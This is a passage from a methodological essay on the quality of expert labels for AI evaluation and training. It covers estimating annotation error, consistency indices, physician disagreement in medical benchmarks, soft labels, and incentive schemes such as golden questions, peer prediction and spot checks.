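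This is a sensible use of a third expert's time, but it misses any mistake that both annotators confidently share. The accuracy estimate would also be rough. If the two annotators agreed on 90% of the 180 answers, the two-judge equation would give an error rate between about 3% and 8%, even if their errors were independent.

*TamilEOT* (2026) shows how to include the agreed items. Its task was deciding whether a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, which is far simpler than grading proofs. The team had a listener check 197 clips. The labels were right on 99.3% of the clips where the two sources of labels agreed and 93.5% of those where they disagreed. Since the sources agreed on 62.3% of the test set, the overall accuracy came to 97.1%.

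The same calculation would correct the error estimate in the example where the experts are all wrong together on 10% of items. They agree on 91.5% of items, and an outside check would find about 11% of those answers wrong. Half of the labels on the remaining 8.5% must be wrong. Combining the two groups gives an overall error rate of 14.5%, which is the true rate.

The developer has to choose the agreed items at random. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected questions about long documents by examining cases where a confident AI system had disagreed with the answer key. This is an efficient way to find errors, but the paper says that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured" without a random audit. If a specialist checks 100 randomly chosen agreed answers and finds no errors, the true error rate among agreed answers is probably below 3%.

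The check must also be more accurate than the labels, or at least have different errors. All seven labellers of the Tamil clips contradicted the listener in the same direction on three clips, and the listener turned out to be wrong about those three. A good check for a proof might be a formal version that a computer can verify, or a specialist who works through the problem from the beginning. Asking another judge of the same kind to read the same proof would add little.

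Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, give some idea of what an outside check of expert grades might find. They used AI models to check 1,000 olympiad-level solutions that experts had graded, then reviewed by hand some of the full-mark proofs in which a model reported an error. Of the proofs reviewed, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had found a critical error in eight out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in nine out of 20.

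These proofs were already under suspicion, so most proofs with full marks will be better than this. The smaller GPT-5-mini rejected about 15% of the proofs with full marks, and in the 20 cases that the team reviewed, half of its objections were to critical errors. If those 20 were typical, around 7% or 8% of the proofs with full marks contained a critical error that the model caught and the experts had missed. Any errors that the model also missed would add to that figure. With only 20 cases, the figure could easily be 4% or 11%. The reviewers had also built the checking method and knew that it had rejected each proof, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

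Outside answers can also improve the Dawid–Skene estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models. Two sets of labels couldn't show how accurate each model was, so the calculation started from 400 human labels. A developer could also keep the checked answers fixed in every round, so that the estimates can't drift back towards a shared mistake. In the example of the five physicians, a few dozen checked cases involving the guideline would be enough to show that the dissenter was right.

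### Giving the same expert the same case twice

Some fields have so few specialists that a developer can't find a second one, let alone one from a different school. It can still ask the same expert to judge some items again. If she reverses her verdict on 10% of the repeated comparisons, at least 5% of her verdicts across both rounds must be wrong, because two conflicting verdicts can't both be right. But she could repeat every verdict and still be wrong, for example if she always picks the longer answer.

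Weiss and Shanteau proposed a measure that also catches people who are consistent because they treat every case alike. *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) argues that an expert must do two things: respond differently to different cases, and respond similarly to similar ones. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, or CWS, divides the first by the second:

CWS = variation between different cases / variation between repeats of the same case

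Suppose three graders each give three proofs a mark out of 10, then mark them again a month later. The first proof has a fatal gap, the second has a gap that the reader could fill, and the third is sound.

| Grader | Fatal gap | Fillable gap | Sound | Between cases | Between repeats | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but variable | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Barely tells them apart | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
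| Rewards length | 8, 9 | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

The variation between repeats is the variance of a grader's two marks for the same proof, averaged over the three proofs. The careful grader's marks of 1 and 3 have a variance of 2, as do her other two pairs. The variation between cases is the variance of the three average marks, doubled because each average comes from two marks. Her averages are 2, 5 and 8, which have a variance of 9, so her variation between cases is 18. Someone who marks at random will score about 1 on a long test.

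The third grader has by far the highest score, even though he gave the best mark to the worst proof, which has a fatal gap but happens to be the longest. He grades by length, and he does so more consistently than the careful grader judges mathematics.

### How well the index tracks accuracy

The original studies separated experts from non-experts by their judgements, and *Performance-based assessment of expertise* applied the index to three earlier studies of experts, including one of auditors. These results are encouraging, but as with seed questions, telling experts from novices is easier than comparing experts with one another.

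*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) reports a stricter test, using tasks with known answers. Twenty students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads under time pressure, and saw every problem twice. Twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine starting points. The researchers ranked everyone by accuracy, then by the index, which used no information about the right answers or the target's position. They also ranked people by how close their responses were to the group's average.

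| Task | Correlation of accuracy ranking with CWS ranking | Correlation of accuracy ranking with closeness to the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Golf putting | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The index is therefore informative about accuracy, though with only 12 golfers the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Closeness to the group predicted accuracy better on both tasks. People do these tasks reasonably well, and their mistakes probably went in different directions, so the average was close to the truth. Weiss and colleagues caution that people may also agree on poor answers. In that case the index has an advantage, because rejecting a false belief that the group shares doesn't lower a person's score.

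In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009) found a case where the index failed. Qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk of flying in various weather conditions. Index scores did not differ significantly between the three groups and were unrelated to flight experience. The pilots distinguished best between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent.

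Pauley and colleagues suspected that people were remembering their earlier ratings, so they added a task to prevent this and ran a second study with qualified pilots. In that study, scores were related to flight experience. It included no geography students, so it doesn't show whether the added task would have helped the scores separate students from pilots. Still, the result is a good reason to disguise repeated items. A developer could wait several weeks, rename the variables in a proof and change its layout. Even then, a mathematician who found a memorable error the first time will probably recognise it.

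The developer must also give every candidate the same cases, because anyone looks more discerning when the cases differ widely. Choosing cases that vary enough in quality takes some knowledge of the field. If all the proofs are about equally good, an excellent grader will give them similar marks and get a low score. Repeats also take a lot of time, since marking 20 proofs a second time at 45 minutes each takes 15 hours.

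Weiss and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for expertise, since someone can get one by responding consistently to an irrelevant feature. A rule that Mahdavi and colleagues built for the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus would do this. It marks a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle", because the models were bad at geometry. Otherwise, it marks the proof correct if it contains a row of three dashes, which OpenAI's reasoning models used to separate sections, and incorrect if it doesn't. The rule matched 65% of the judges' labels, although it ignores the mathematics. Its labels would not vary between repeats, so its index would be infinite. Planting an error in a proof would expose the rule, because a change such as reversing an inequality sign would not affect the label.

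## What to do when qualified experts disagree

Estimating accuracy from agreement treats every disagreement as somebody's mistake. This is reasonable for proofs, which are either sound or unsound, but less reasonable for the professional work in GDPval, because two good lawyers can prefer different memos. Graders in GDPval agreed 71% of the time.

Experts disagree for at least four reasons. A developer can often tell which one applies by asking both experts to explain their answers.

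| Source of disagreement | What the explanations reveal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One expert withdraws her answer once she sees the line she misread | Adjudicate |
| Missing information | Both say "it depends" and name a fact that the item leaves out | Repair the item |
| An unclear criterion | They describe the answer in the same way but grade it differently | Rewrite the criterion |
| A difference of professional opinion | They agree on the facts and on what the criterion means, and still differ | Record both views |

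The wrong remedy for a disagreement can make things worse. If a question leaves out the patient's age, a third physician asked to settle the dispute can only guess the age too. If the experts belong to different schools of thought, the third physician will probably side with her own school, and the dataset will show the question as settled. If one expert misread a line, recording both answers preserves the mistake as though it were an opinion.

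Slips account for a minority of disagreements among ordinary annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why annotators disagreed in two collections of preference data. Errors in the answers, which people can miss or forgive, played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in one collection and 24% in the other. Differences over answer length played a part in 38% and 44%, and unclear requests in about a fifth of both. These annotators were not domain experts, and taste probably matters less in medicine than in the general requests they judged.

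### Physicians' judgements in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. Physicians wrote the grading criteria, and OpenAI had more than one physician judge whether the same answer met the same criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

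Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in the marks depended on the grader and on the criterion.

| Component | Share of variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians pass more answers than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are easier to meet |
| Left over | 81.8% | Everything else |

Attributing the whole 81.8% to noise in physicians' judgement overstates that noise. Even if physicians agreed on every case, the marks would vary because some answers meet their criterion and others don't, and the calculation has no separate term for the answer. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. If two marks differ in 22.5% of cases, the variance within a case is half of that, or about 0.11, compared with a total of 0.18. Disagreement that leniency doesn't explain accounts for about 60% of the variance, and the remaining 22% is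 variation between answers on which the physicians agree.

Sixty per cent is still a lot, and most of it is hard to explain. The criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, a model that used features such as the length of the answer picked the disputed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer therefore can't rely on such features to decide which cases need a second opinion.

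The most useful clue came from 8,526 cases in which other physicians had tagged the user's question by the kind of uncertainty it contained.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement among the physicians by 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, perhaps because they were judging answers rather than treating patients. Physicians can agree that an answer acknowledges uncertainty properly even when nobody knows which treatment is best.

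The tags explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Even so, if clearer questions brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, nearly a third of the disputes in these cases would disappear (about 500 of about 1,640). The real gain could be smaller, because questions with missing context may also involve criteria that are harder to judge.

### Is it pointless to screen individual physicians?

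These results could suggest that choosing physicians carefully makes little difference. Differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with statistically unusual grading, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

But the 2.4% measures differences in how lenient physicians are, and two equally lenient physicians can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose 77 of 100 answers meet their criterion. One physician passes exactly those 77. Another passes 77 at random, so he is right on about 65 of the 100. If 60% of a team graded perfectly and 40% guessed in this way, the physician's share of the variance would be zero, but pairs of physicians would still disagree on about 23% of cases, close to the 22.5% in HealthBench. It is very unlikely that 40% of HealthBench's physicians were guessing, but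 these two figures can't rule it out.

Removing seven people from a group of 186 couldn't have changed the disagreement rate much either. If they graded a typical amount, they took part in about 8% of the cases. Even if they had disagreed with their colleagues on 40% of those, removing them would have lowered the overall rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. The rate fell by much less than that, which suggests that these seven weren't causing many of the disputes, but removing them didn't test the other 179.

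HealthBench also lacks the data to show who was wrong. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two physician graders, so nearly every dispute is one against one. No physician graded the same case twice, so some disputes may involve a grade that the physician would have changed a week later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

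Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether physicians agree more when they grade within their own specialty, and found no effect (p = 0.40). They acknowledge that this was a weak test. The physicians were anonymous, so Borgohain and Mariathas had an AI model assign a specialty to each case, then inferred each physician's specialty from the cases she graded most often. A cardiologist who mostly received family medicine questions would count as a family doctor. On average, only about 42% of a physician's cases fell within her inferred specialty.

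Screening might therefore matter a great deal or very little. To find out, researchers would need to give all of the physicians items with known answers, such as planted errors.

### When experts read a criterion differently

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) made another large comparison in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical test built at Alibaba. Two separate groups of physicians graded 11 models' answers to 250 cases, using 30 criteria written for each case, which gave 82,500 matched decisions. The first group had 90 physicians, including 80 residents, who were still in specialist training. The second group was more senior, with 45 physicians and no residents.

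Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of two scores for how well the two groups' marks match, one for "met" and one for "not met". Macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the models, with a mean of 0.772. Physicians in HealthBench scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme.

Raw agreement doesn't show this difference. Both groups in ClinConsensus marked about half of the criteria as met, so a macro-F1 of 0.77 corresponds to agreement on about 77% of decisions, where guessing at the same rates would give 50%. HealthBench's physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but guessing would give 65% there because most answers passed. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who judged whether answers were correct agreed 84.1% of the time, more often than those in ClinConsensus or HealthBench.

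The groups in ClinConsensus differed in seniority, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often physicians within the same group agreed. Their figures therefore don't show whether residents and senior physicians grade differently.

Some of the disputes clearly came from the criteria. One case describes a patient with long-standing diabetes, blood pressure of 160/98, chest tightness on exertion and near-fainting. The two groups' agreement was 0.921 on the answer from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but only 0.253 on the answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which gave a plausible overview. The lower figure is far below what guessing would produce, which suggests that the groups were consistently applying opposite rules. Many of the criteria required specifics, such as when to seek emergency care, and the physicians differed over whether general advice was enough.

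A more specific criterion would settle this disagreement before grading starts. "Covers emergency signs" could become "names at least two symptoms for which the patient should call an ambulance". *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports that two lawyers who graded answers against detailed lists of legal issues reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is encouraging, but it comes from only two lawyers and doesn't show how well they would have agreed using vaguer criteria.

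Rewriting criteria also has limits. In HealthBench, experts disagreed more on criteria that called for more value judgement, but this factor and the lengths of the criterion and the answer together explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. Very specific criteria can miss a serious fault that nobody thought to list.

### Differences of professional opinion

Psychiatry provides the clearest evidence of experts who disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising on examples, the psychiatrists rated eight qualities of each answer, such as correctness and empathy. Differences between the answers accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in ratings,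 depending on the quality. The rest came from differences between the raters and from error. The psychiatrists disagreed more on answers about suicide than on answers about ADHD.

In interviews, one psychiatrist said they always asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and never try again. The third gave the most weight to the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging them produces a rating that reflects nobody's judgement.

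Jafari and colleagues' most dramatic example of a conflict of values is less convincing. One item asked how clearly the answer conveyed the limits of an AI system. The third psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 because few explicitly reminded the user that the answer came from an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The developer can resolve this disagreement by deciding how often its chatbot should give such reminders and writing that into the criterion. A disagreement over whether warmth matters more than caution in a crisis is much harder to resolve this way. With only three raters, each philosophy is represented by one person, so the study can't show how common any of them is.

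A further expert's ruling may not help when opinions really differ. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 20 emergency physicians how soon people with various symptoms should get care. Five physicians judged each case independently, choosing home monitoring, a doctor within weeks, a doctor within 24–48 hours, or the emergency department now. They could choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible. Of 667 cases, 217 remained too divided for one agreed answer. A physician then reviewed 20 of the most divided cases and agreed with the panel's middle answer in only six.

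Some of these disagreements probably arose because the experts were missing facts, since 133 of the 217 cases were messages patients had posted on Reddit. A developer should therefore check simpler explanations, such as missing facts, before concluding that experts hold different views.

### A procedure and a worked case

Suppose a user writes, "My calf has been sore and a bit swollen for two days. How soon should I see a doctor?" Five physicians, working separately, each choose one of AcuityBench's four levels, and their votes change as the developer addresses possible causes of disagreement.

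| Stage | Home | Weeks | 24–48 hours | Now | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Missing facts added | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Options reworded | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Slip corrected | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Abstention allowed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The developer begins repairing the item by asking the physicians which facts would change their answers, and they mention recent travel and breathlessness. In the new version, the user is 54, only one leg is swollen, she took a ten-hour flight last week, and she is breathing normally. A blood clot is now a serious possibility, so nobody recommends staying at home. Ideally, new physicians would judge the repaired item, because the original five may stick to their earlier answers.

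But real users will still leave out such facts, and a model trained only on complete questions may never learn to ask for them. The developer should keep the original message as a separate item, with a criterion such as "asks about recent travel and breathlessness".

Next, the developer checks the wording of the options. One physician chose "emergency department now" only because her local clinic has no scanner, though she thinks the user could safely wait until tomorrow. The option combined how soon the user needs care with where to get it. When the developer rewrites the options to cover timing alone, this physician changes her answer to "24–48 hours".

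The physician who still says "weeks" then has to exchange written reasons with a colleague, and realises she overlooked the flight. If this exchange had come earlier, the physicians would have spent it arguing about facts that nobody had.

One of those who chose "24–48 hours" is a dermatologist who hasn't treated a clot since her training. She abstains once the developer allows it. The developer should have offered this option from the start, and should also ask experts why they abstain. "Outside my field" means that the item needs a different expert, and "I can't tell from this" means that it needs repair. "Both are defensible" is itself a judgement, and Linzmayer and colleagues counted it as support for both levels. They also let physicians vote to remove unsuitable items, which eliminated eight of 675.

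The developer also needs to count abstentions. If unsure experts abstain on difficult cases, the confident ones who remain may look unanimous.

The four physicians are now evenly split between "now" and "24–48 hours". They agree on the facts and on what the options mean, but disagree about how much risk justifies a night in an emergency department. The developer records the split. All four still reject waiting for weeks, so the developer can train the model to strongly prefer either answer to that one.

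### One label or the whole spread

Researchers have good reasons to force a single label. A chatbot can't tell a user both to go to hospital now and to wait until tomorrow. Many questions also have one right answer, and a proof is either sound or not, even if experts split three to two. Small panels also measure the spread of opinion badly. If the profession is evenly split, a panel of five randomly chosen physicians will be unanimous one time in 16, and a panel of two will agree half the time. Two graders per case, as in most of HealthBench, are far too few to measure the spread on any one case.

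The case for keeping each expert's vote is that a developer can reduce the votes to one label later but can't recover discarded votes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity and not incompetence, so the shares of their votes, called soft labels, are a better training target than the winning answer. For a reward model trained on soft labels, a three-to-two vote sets a target gap of only 0.41 between the two answers' scores. Training on only the winning answer instead pushes the model to keep widening the gap, as if everyone had agreed.

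Soft labels can also improve accuracy. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that they raised accuracy on a set of ambiguous images by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points, beyond the gain from correcting the majority label. This result may not carry over from images to medical advice, though, and the study scored accuracy against the answer that most people chose.

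Training an ordinary reward model on every vote may not be enough to capture disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tried this and found that the model favored one answer as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. They then built a reward model that estimates both an average score for each answer and how much people's scores vary. It predicted individual preferences about as well as an ordinary model, with 66% accuracy. Given one pair of answers that divided annotators and one on which they agreed, it identified the divided pair about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary model trained on majority labels. This is still too unreliable to replace second opinions.

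Developers also need to change how they score a model trained on the share of annotators who chose each answer. If 62% of people choose an answer and the model gives it a probability of 62%, a test based on majority labels penalises the model for being underconfident, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out.

On balance, developers should store every vote with its reason, and assign a single label only when the question has a factual answer or they have a policy to apply. In the calf case, the policy might be to choose the more urgent advice when physicians split evenly, as Linzmayer and colleagues did to break ties in models' answers. The chatbot would then tell the user to go now, and the stored votes would show that half of the panel thought this was excessive. If emergency departments later complained of too many such visits,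 the developer could change the policy without paying the physicians to grade the case again.

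## Paying for careful judgement that the payer cannot see

Keeping every expert's vote is worthwhile only if the experts thought before they voted. A physician who could easily spot a dangerous answer may still skim it, and the record of her vote won't show whether she read carefully.

Economists call something a credence good when the buyer can't judge its quality even after buying it. Car repairs are a common example, because the driver knows that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Expert judgements are credence goods for a developer whose researchers can't follow the reasoning behind them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as moral hazard: annotators choose how careful to be, and care takes effort, but they don't bear all the consequences of carelessness. The paper adds that bad labels often come from exhaustion or lack of expertise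 rather than an intention to cheat. Better incentives can encourage tired experts to take breaks but won't correct errors caused by a lack of expertise.

### What ordinary incentives can correct

A physician paid $90 per comparison earns $120 an hour if she takes 45 minutes over each one, and $540 an hour if she skims each in ten. Paying her $120 an hour instead removes the reward for speed, but then she earns as much for leaving the page open as for reading it. Time spent is also weak evidence of care. OpenAI found that programmers who spent about 50 minutes on each item still missed many planted bugs.

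The price per item can mislead even buyers who can spot bad work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" is singular or plural. The researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 online workers but pay all of them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number from local students cost $68.75, so the students were cheaper despite their higher price per item. A developer buying grades for proofs may not be able to tell which graders to disregard.

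Reputation helps only if somebody eventually learns how good the work was. A researcher who can't judge the grades will rate an annotator on visible things such as punctuality and fluent explanations, which gives the annotator good reason to focus on those.

Annotators who expect more work have more to lose if they are caught skimming. Suppose skimming saves a physician time that she values at $500 a week, and losing the contract would leave her $10,000 worse off. She does better by working carefully if the developer has more than a 5% chance of catching her in any given week. If the developer never checks, even a promise of ten years' work gives her no reason to read more closely. The prospect of repeat work also matters less to specialists who can easily earn the same elsewhere.

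Liability works when someone can trace harm to a particular decision. A physician who misreads a scan may be liable to the patient, but developers pool labels from many annotators and often mix in AI-written data. Liu and colleagues point out that the finished model's performance is almost no guide to any one annotator's work. A contract can still penalise provable misconduct, such as sharing an account. Penalising honest mistakes would probably make experts abstain or hedge more often.

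### How many items must an inspector check?

All of these incentives depend on some way of detecting careless work. The traditional one is to have a senior expert re-examine a sample. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who treats a share η of items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. She then agrees with the inspector at a rate of

(1 + c × η) / 2

where *c* measures how clear-cut the comparisons are. If a share *p* of careful people would prefer the first answer, and the inspector is one of those people, *c* is (2p − 1)², averaged over the items.

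The table compares an annotator who is always careful with one who guesses on a fifth of the items. The last column shows how many checks are needed to keep the chance of misjudging either annotator to 5% or less.

| How careful people split | Always careful: agrees with inspector | Guesses on a fifth: agrees with inspector | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 100% | 90% | 29 |
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 75.6% | about 440 |
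| 70 to 30 | 58% | 56.4% | about 10,000 |

Close comparisons are nearly useless for checking whether an annotator was careful, because careful people often disagree about them. Liu and colleagues also calculated a limit on how well any inspection method can perform, even if the inspector knows how the population would split on every pair. For three of four public preference datasets, an inspector would need to check between 100 and 500 items per annotator to reach a reasonable error rate. The fourth dataset had clearer choices, and an inspector would need to check far fewer items.

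An annotator who labels 1,000 items a week would therefore need a few hundred checks a week. Liu and colleagues note that a company that could afford this could hire the inspectors to do the labelling, but would then have to assess the inspectors. Specialist work takes longer to check, and 300 checks at 45 minutes each take 225 hours.

Their alternative is to show annotators some items twice. If a careful annotator contradicts herself on 5% of repeats, one who guesses on a fifth of items will contradict herself on 14%. Telling the two apart takes about 110 repeated items, however divided the population is. In calculations for two of the datasets, this method beat the best possible inspection over a wide range of sample sizes. But the model assumes that careless annotators answer at random, and a bonus for consistency would also reward anyone who always picks the longer answer.

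The company must also decide how to base pay on the checks. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Both cost the company more than paying for care it could observe directly, because annotators dislike having luck affect their pay. With *n* checks, this extra cost shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay, but only to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would cut it to a quarter under rising pay and to about 44% under a bonus. The bonus does worse because an annotator who is sure of passing can take less care until she is only just above the threshold.

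### Golden questions

A golden question is an item with a near-certain answer that the company mixes in with ordinary items. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a contract that pays everyone a base amount and adds a bonus for those who do well enough on these questions. The correct answers have to be near-certain so that an annotator's mistake indicates carelessness and not a different opinion. The questions must also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will be careful only on them.

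The team found such questions by selecting the pairs for which a reward model's confidence was highest. For the top tenth of pairs by confidence, the model's prediction matched the human label more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets.

They then recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions. Half the participants saw these two disguised, while the other half saw them with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone received £1, plus £0.50 if they got both golden questions right.

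| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven: passed | Accuracy on the other seven: failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed the golden questions did better on the rest than people who failed them, and this gap was four points wider with the disguised questions. But with seven questions per person, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about five points. The experiment shows that golden questions can help identify people who were already careful. It doesn't show that a bonus makes people more careful, because everyone was offered the same one.

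Two golden questions also give annotators only a weak incentive to read carefully. Someone who guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, so reading all nine pairs carefully raises expected pay by at most 37.5p. With ten golden questions and a pass mark of nine, a guesser passes about 1% of the time, while someone with a 97% chance of getting each question right passes about 97% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

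### Who can write them for specialists?

Researchers can take golden questions from items that earlier annotators agreed on. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) chose four test questions this way for people labelling interview quotes about vaccination. This requires no expertise, but if the earlier annotators shared an error, an expert who answers correctly loses her bonus. Selecting questions by a reward model's certainty has the same weakness, because the reward model learned from annotators.

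Near-certain answers also tend to be easy ones, and an expert can usually recognise an easy question. A cardiologist could read each case only long enough to see whether it was routine, answer the routine ones properly and guess on the rest. She would collect every bonus, and the developer would get careless answers on the cases it hired a cardiologist to judge. The Prolific experiment can't rule this out, because its other seven questions had fairly clear answers too.

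Golden questions for specialists therefore need to be hard to answer, but the answers must be easy to defend once explained. Planted errors can meet this requirement, as can items that two experts have solved separately. At the earlier estimate of $29,000 per 100 double-solved items, 50 golden questions would cost about $14,500. The developer could use them with many annotators but would have to replace them regularly, because annotators who compare notes will notice which items recur.

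*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to measure attention without golden questions. It is meant for chatbot users who compare two answers to their own queries, where the company can't choose the questions or ask for repeats. The company generates one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, someone who picks it 50% of the time is probably clicking at random.

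The company has to know the 70% figure first. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive while comparing two models of similar quality, or attentive only a fifth of the time while comparing two models of which one is always better. Cai and Li suggest estimating the figure by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples. In a specialist field, this again requires trustworthy experts. The method could also rate a specialist as inattentive for preferring the weaker model's answers with good reason, and if the stronger model writes more, it would rate anyone who picks the longer answer as attentive.

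### Paying experts to agree

Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their answers relate to one another's, so it needs no answer key. Paying for simple agreement would fail immediately, since everyone could answer "A" every time and collect the maximum. A better rule subtracts the agreement one would expect anyway:

pay = agreement on the same item − agreement on unrelated items

The developer measures the second term by comparing one expert's verdict on one item with her colleague's verdict on a different item. Suppose the right answer is A half the time, careful experts are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two careful experts agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, so each earns 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 on average. The table also includes experts who always pick the longer answer, on the assumption that it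 is right half the time.

| First expert | Second expert | Agree on the same item | Agree on unrelated items | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Guesses | Careful | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always "A" | Always "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Picks the longer | Careful | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Picks the longer | Picks the longer | 95% | 50% | 0.45 |

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this rule to questions with more than two answers. It proves that honest reporting pays at least as much as any other stable pattern of behaviour, and more than answering without looking at the items, whether by guessing or by always answering "A".

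The last row shows why this guarantee isn't enough. Two experts who pick the longer answer have looked at the items, but only at their length, which takes a second to see. They occasionally misjudge which answer is longer, so they agree 95% of the time. Each earns 0.45, more than two careful experts would, and avoids most of the work.

They don't need to conspire, either. In this example, even a conscientious expert earns more by reading the proofs carefully only if more than 58% of her colleagues do the same. The share needed to make it worth her while is higher, because reading carefully takes effort.

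### Occasional checks against the truth

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this problem is general. Their running example is students grading one another's essays, where everyone can see the length and the grammatical mistakes at a glance. A payment rule based only on the reports can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about grammar. They prove that for any such rule that works without advance knowledge of how people's observations are related, there are some situations where everyone is better off reporting the easy observation. In earlier experiments, people reported truthfully in some studies and colluded on uninformative answers in another.

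A simpler proposal is to compare a random share of the work with a trusted evaluation and pay a flat amount for everything else. Suppose an expert earns a $200 bonus for each correct verdict on a checked item. If she is right 90% of the time when she is careful and 50% of the time when she just picks the longer answer, being careful raises her expected bonus by $80 per checked item. If she values the extra effort at $40 per item, the larger bonus covers it when the developer checks at least half the items, whatever her colleagues do.

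Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction on the unchecked items requires at least as many checks as flat pay does, for every peer rule of this kind they knew of. Suppose the developer adds a peer payment of $100 times the score in the table. If everyone else is picking the longer answer, an expert who starts reading carefully gives up $45 on each unchecked item, so it pays her to switch only if the developer checks at least 68% of items. Even if the whole team could switch together, careful work would pay better only above 57%.

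Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that this result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues add up pay item by item, but a tournament, which pays people by rank, often motivates them more cheaply. Gao and colleagues also hold the size of the payments fixed. In the example above, raising the bonus to $2,000 would cut the necessary checks from 50% to 5% while keeping the expected cost of bonuses at $90 per item. But experts would then depend on rare, large payments, and most people would want extra pay for that risk.

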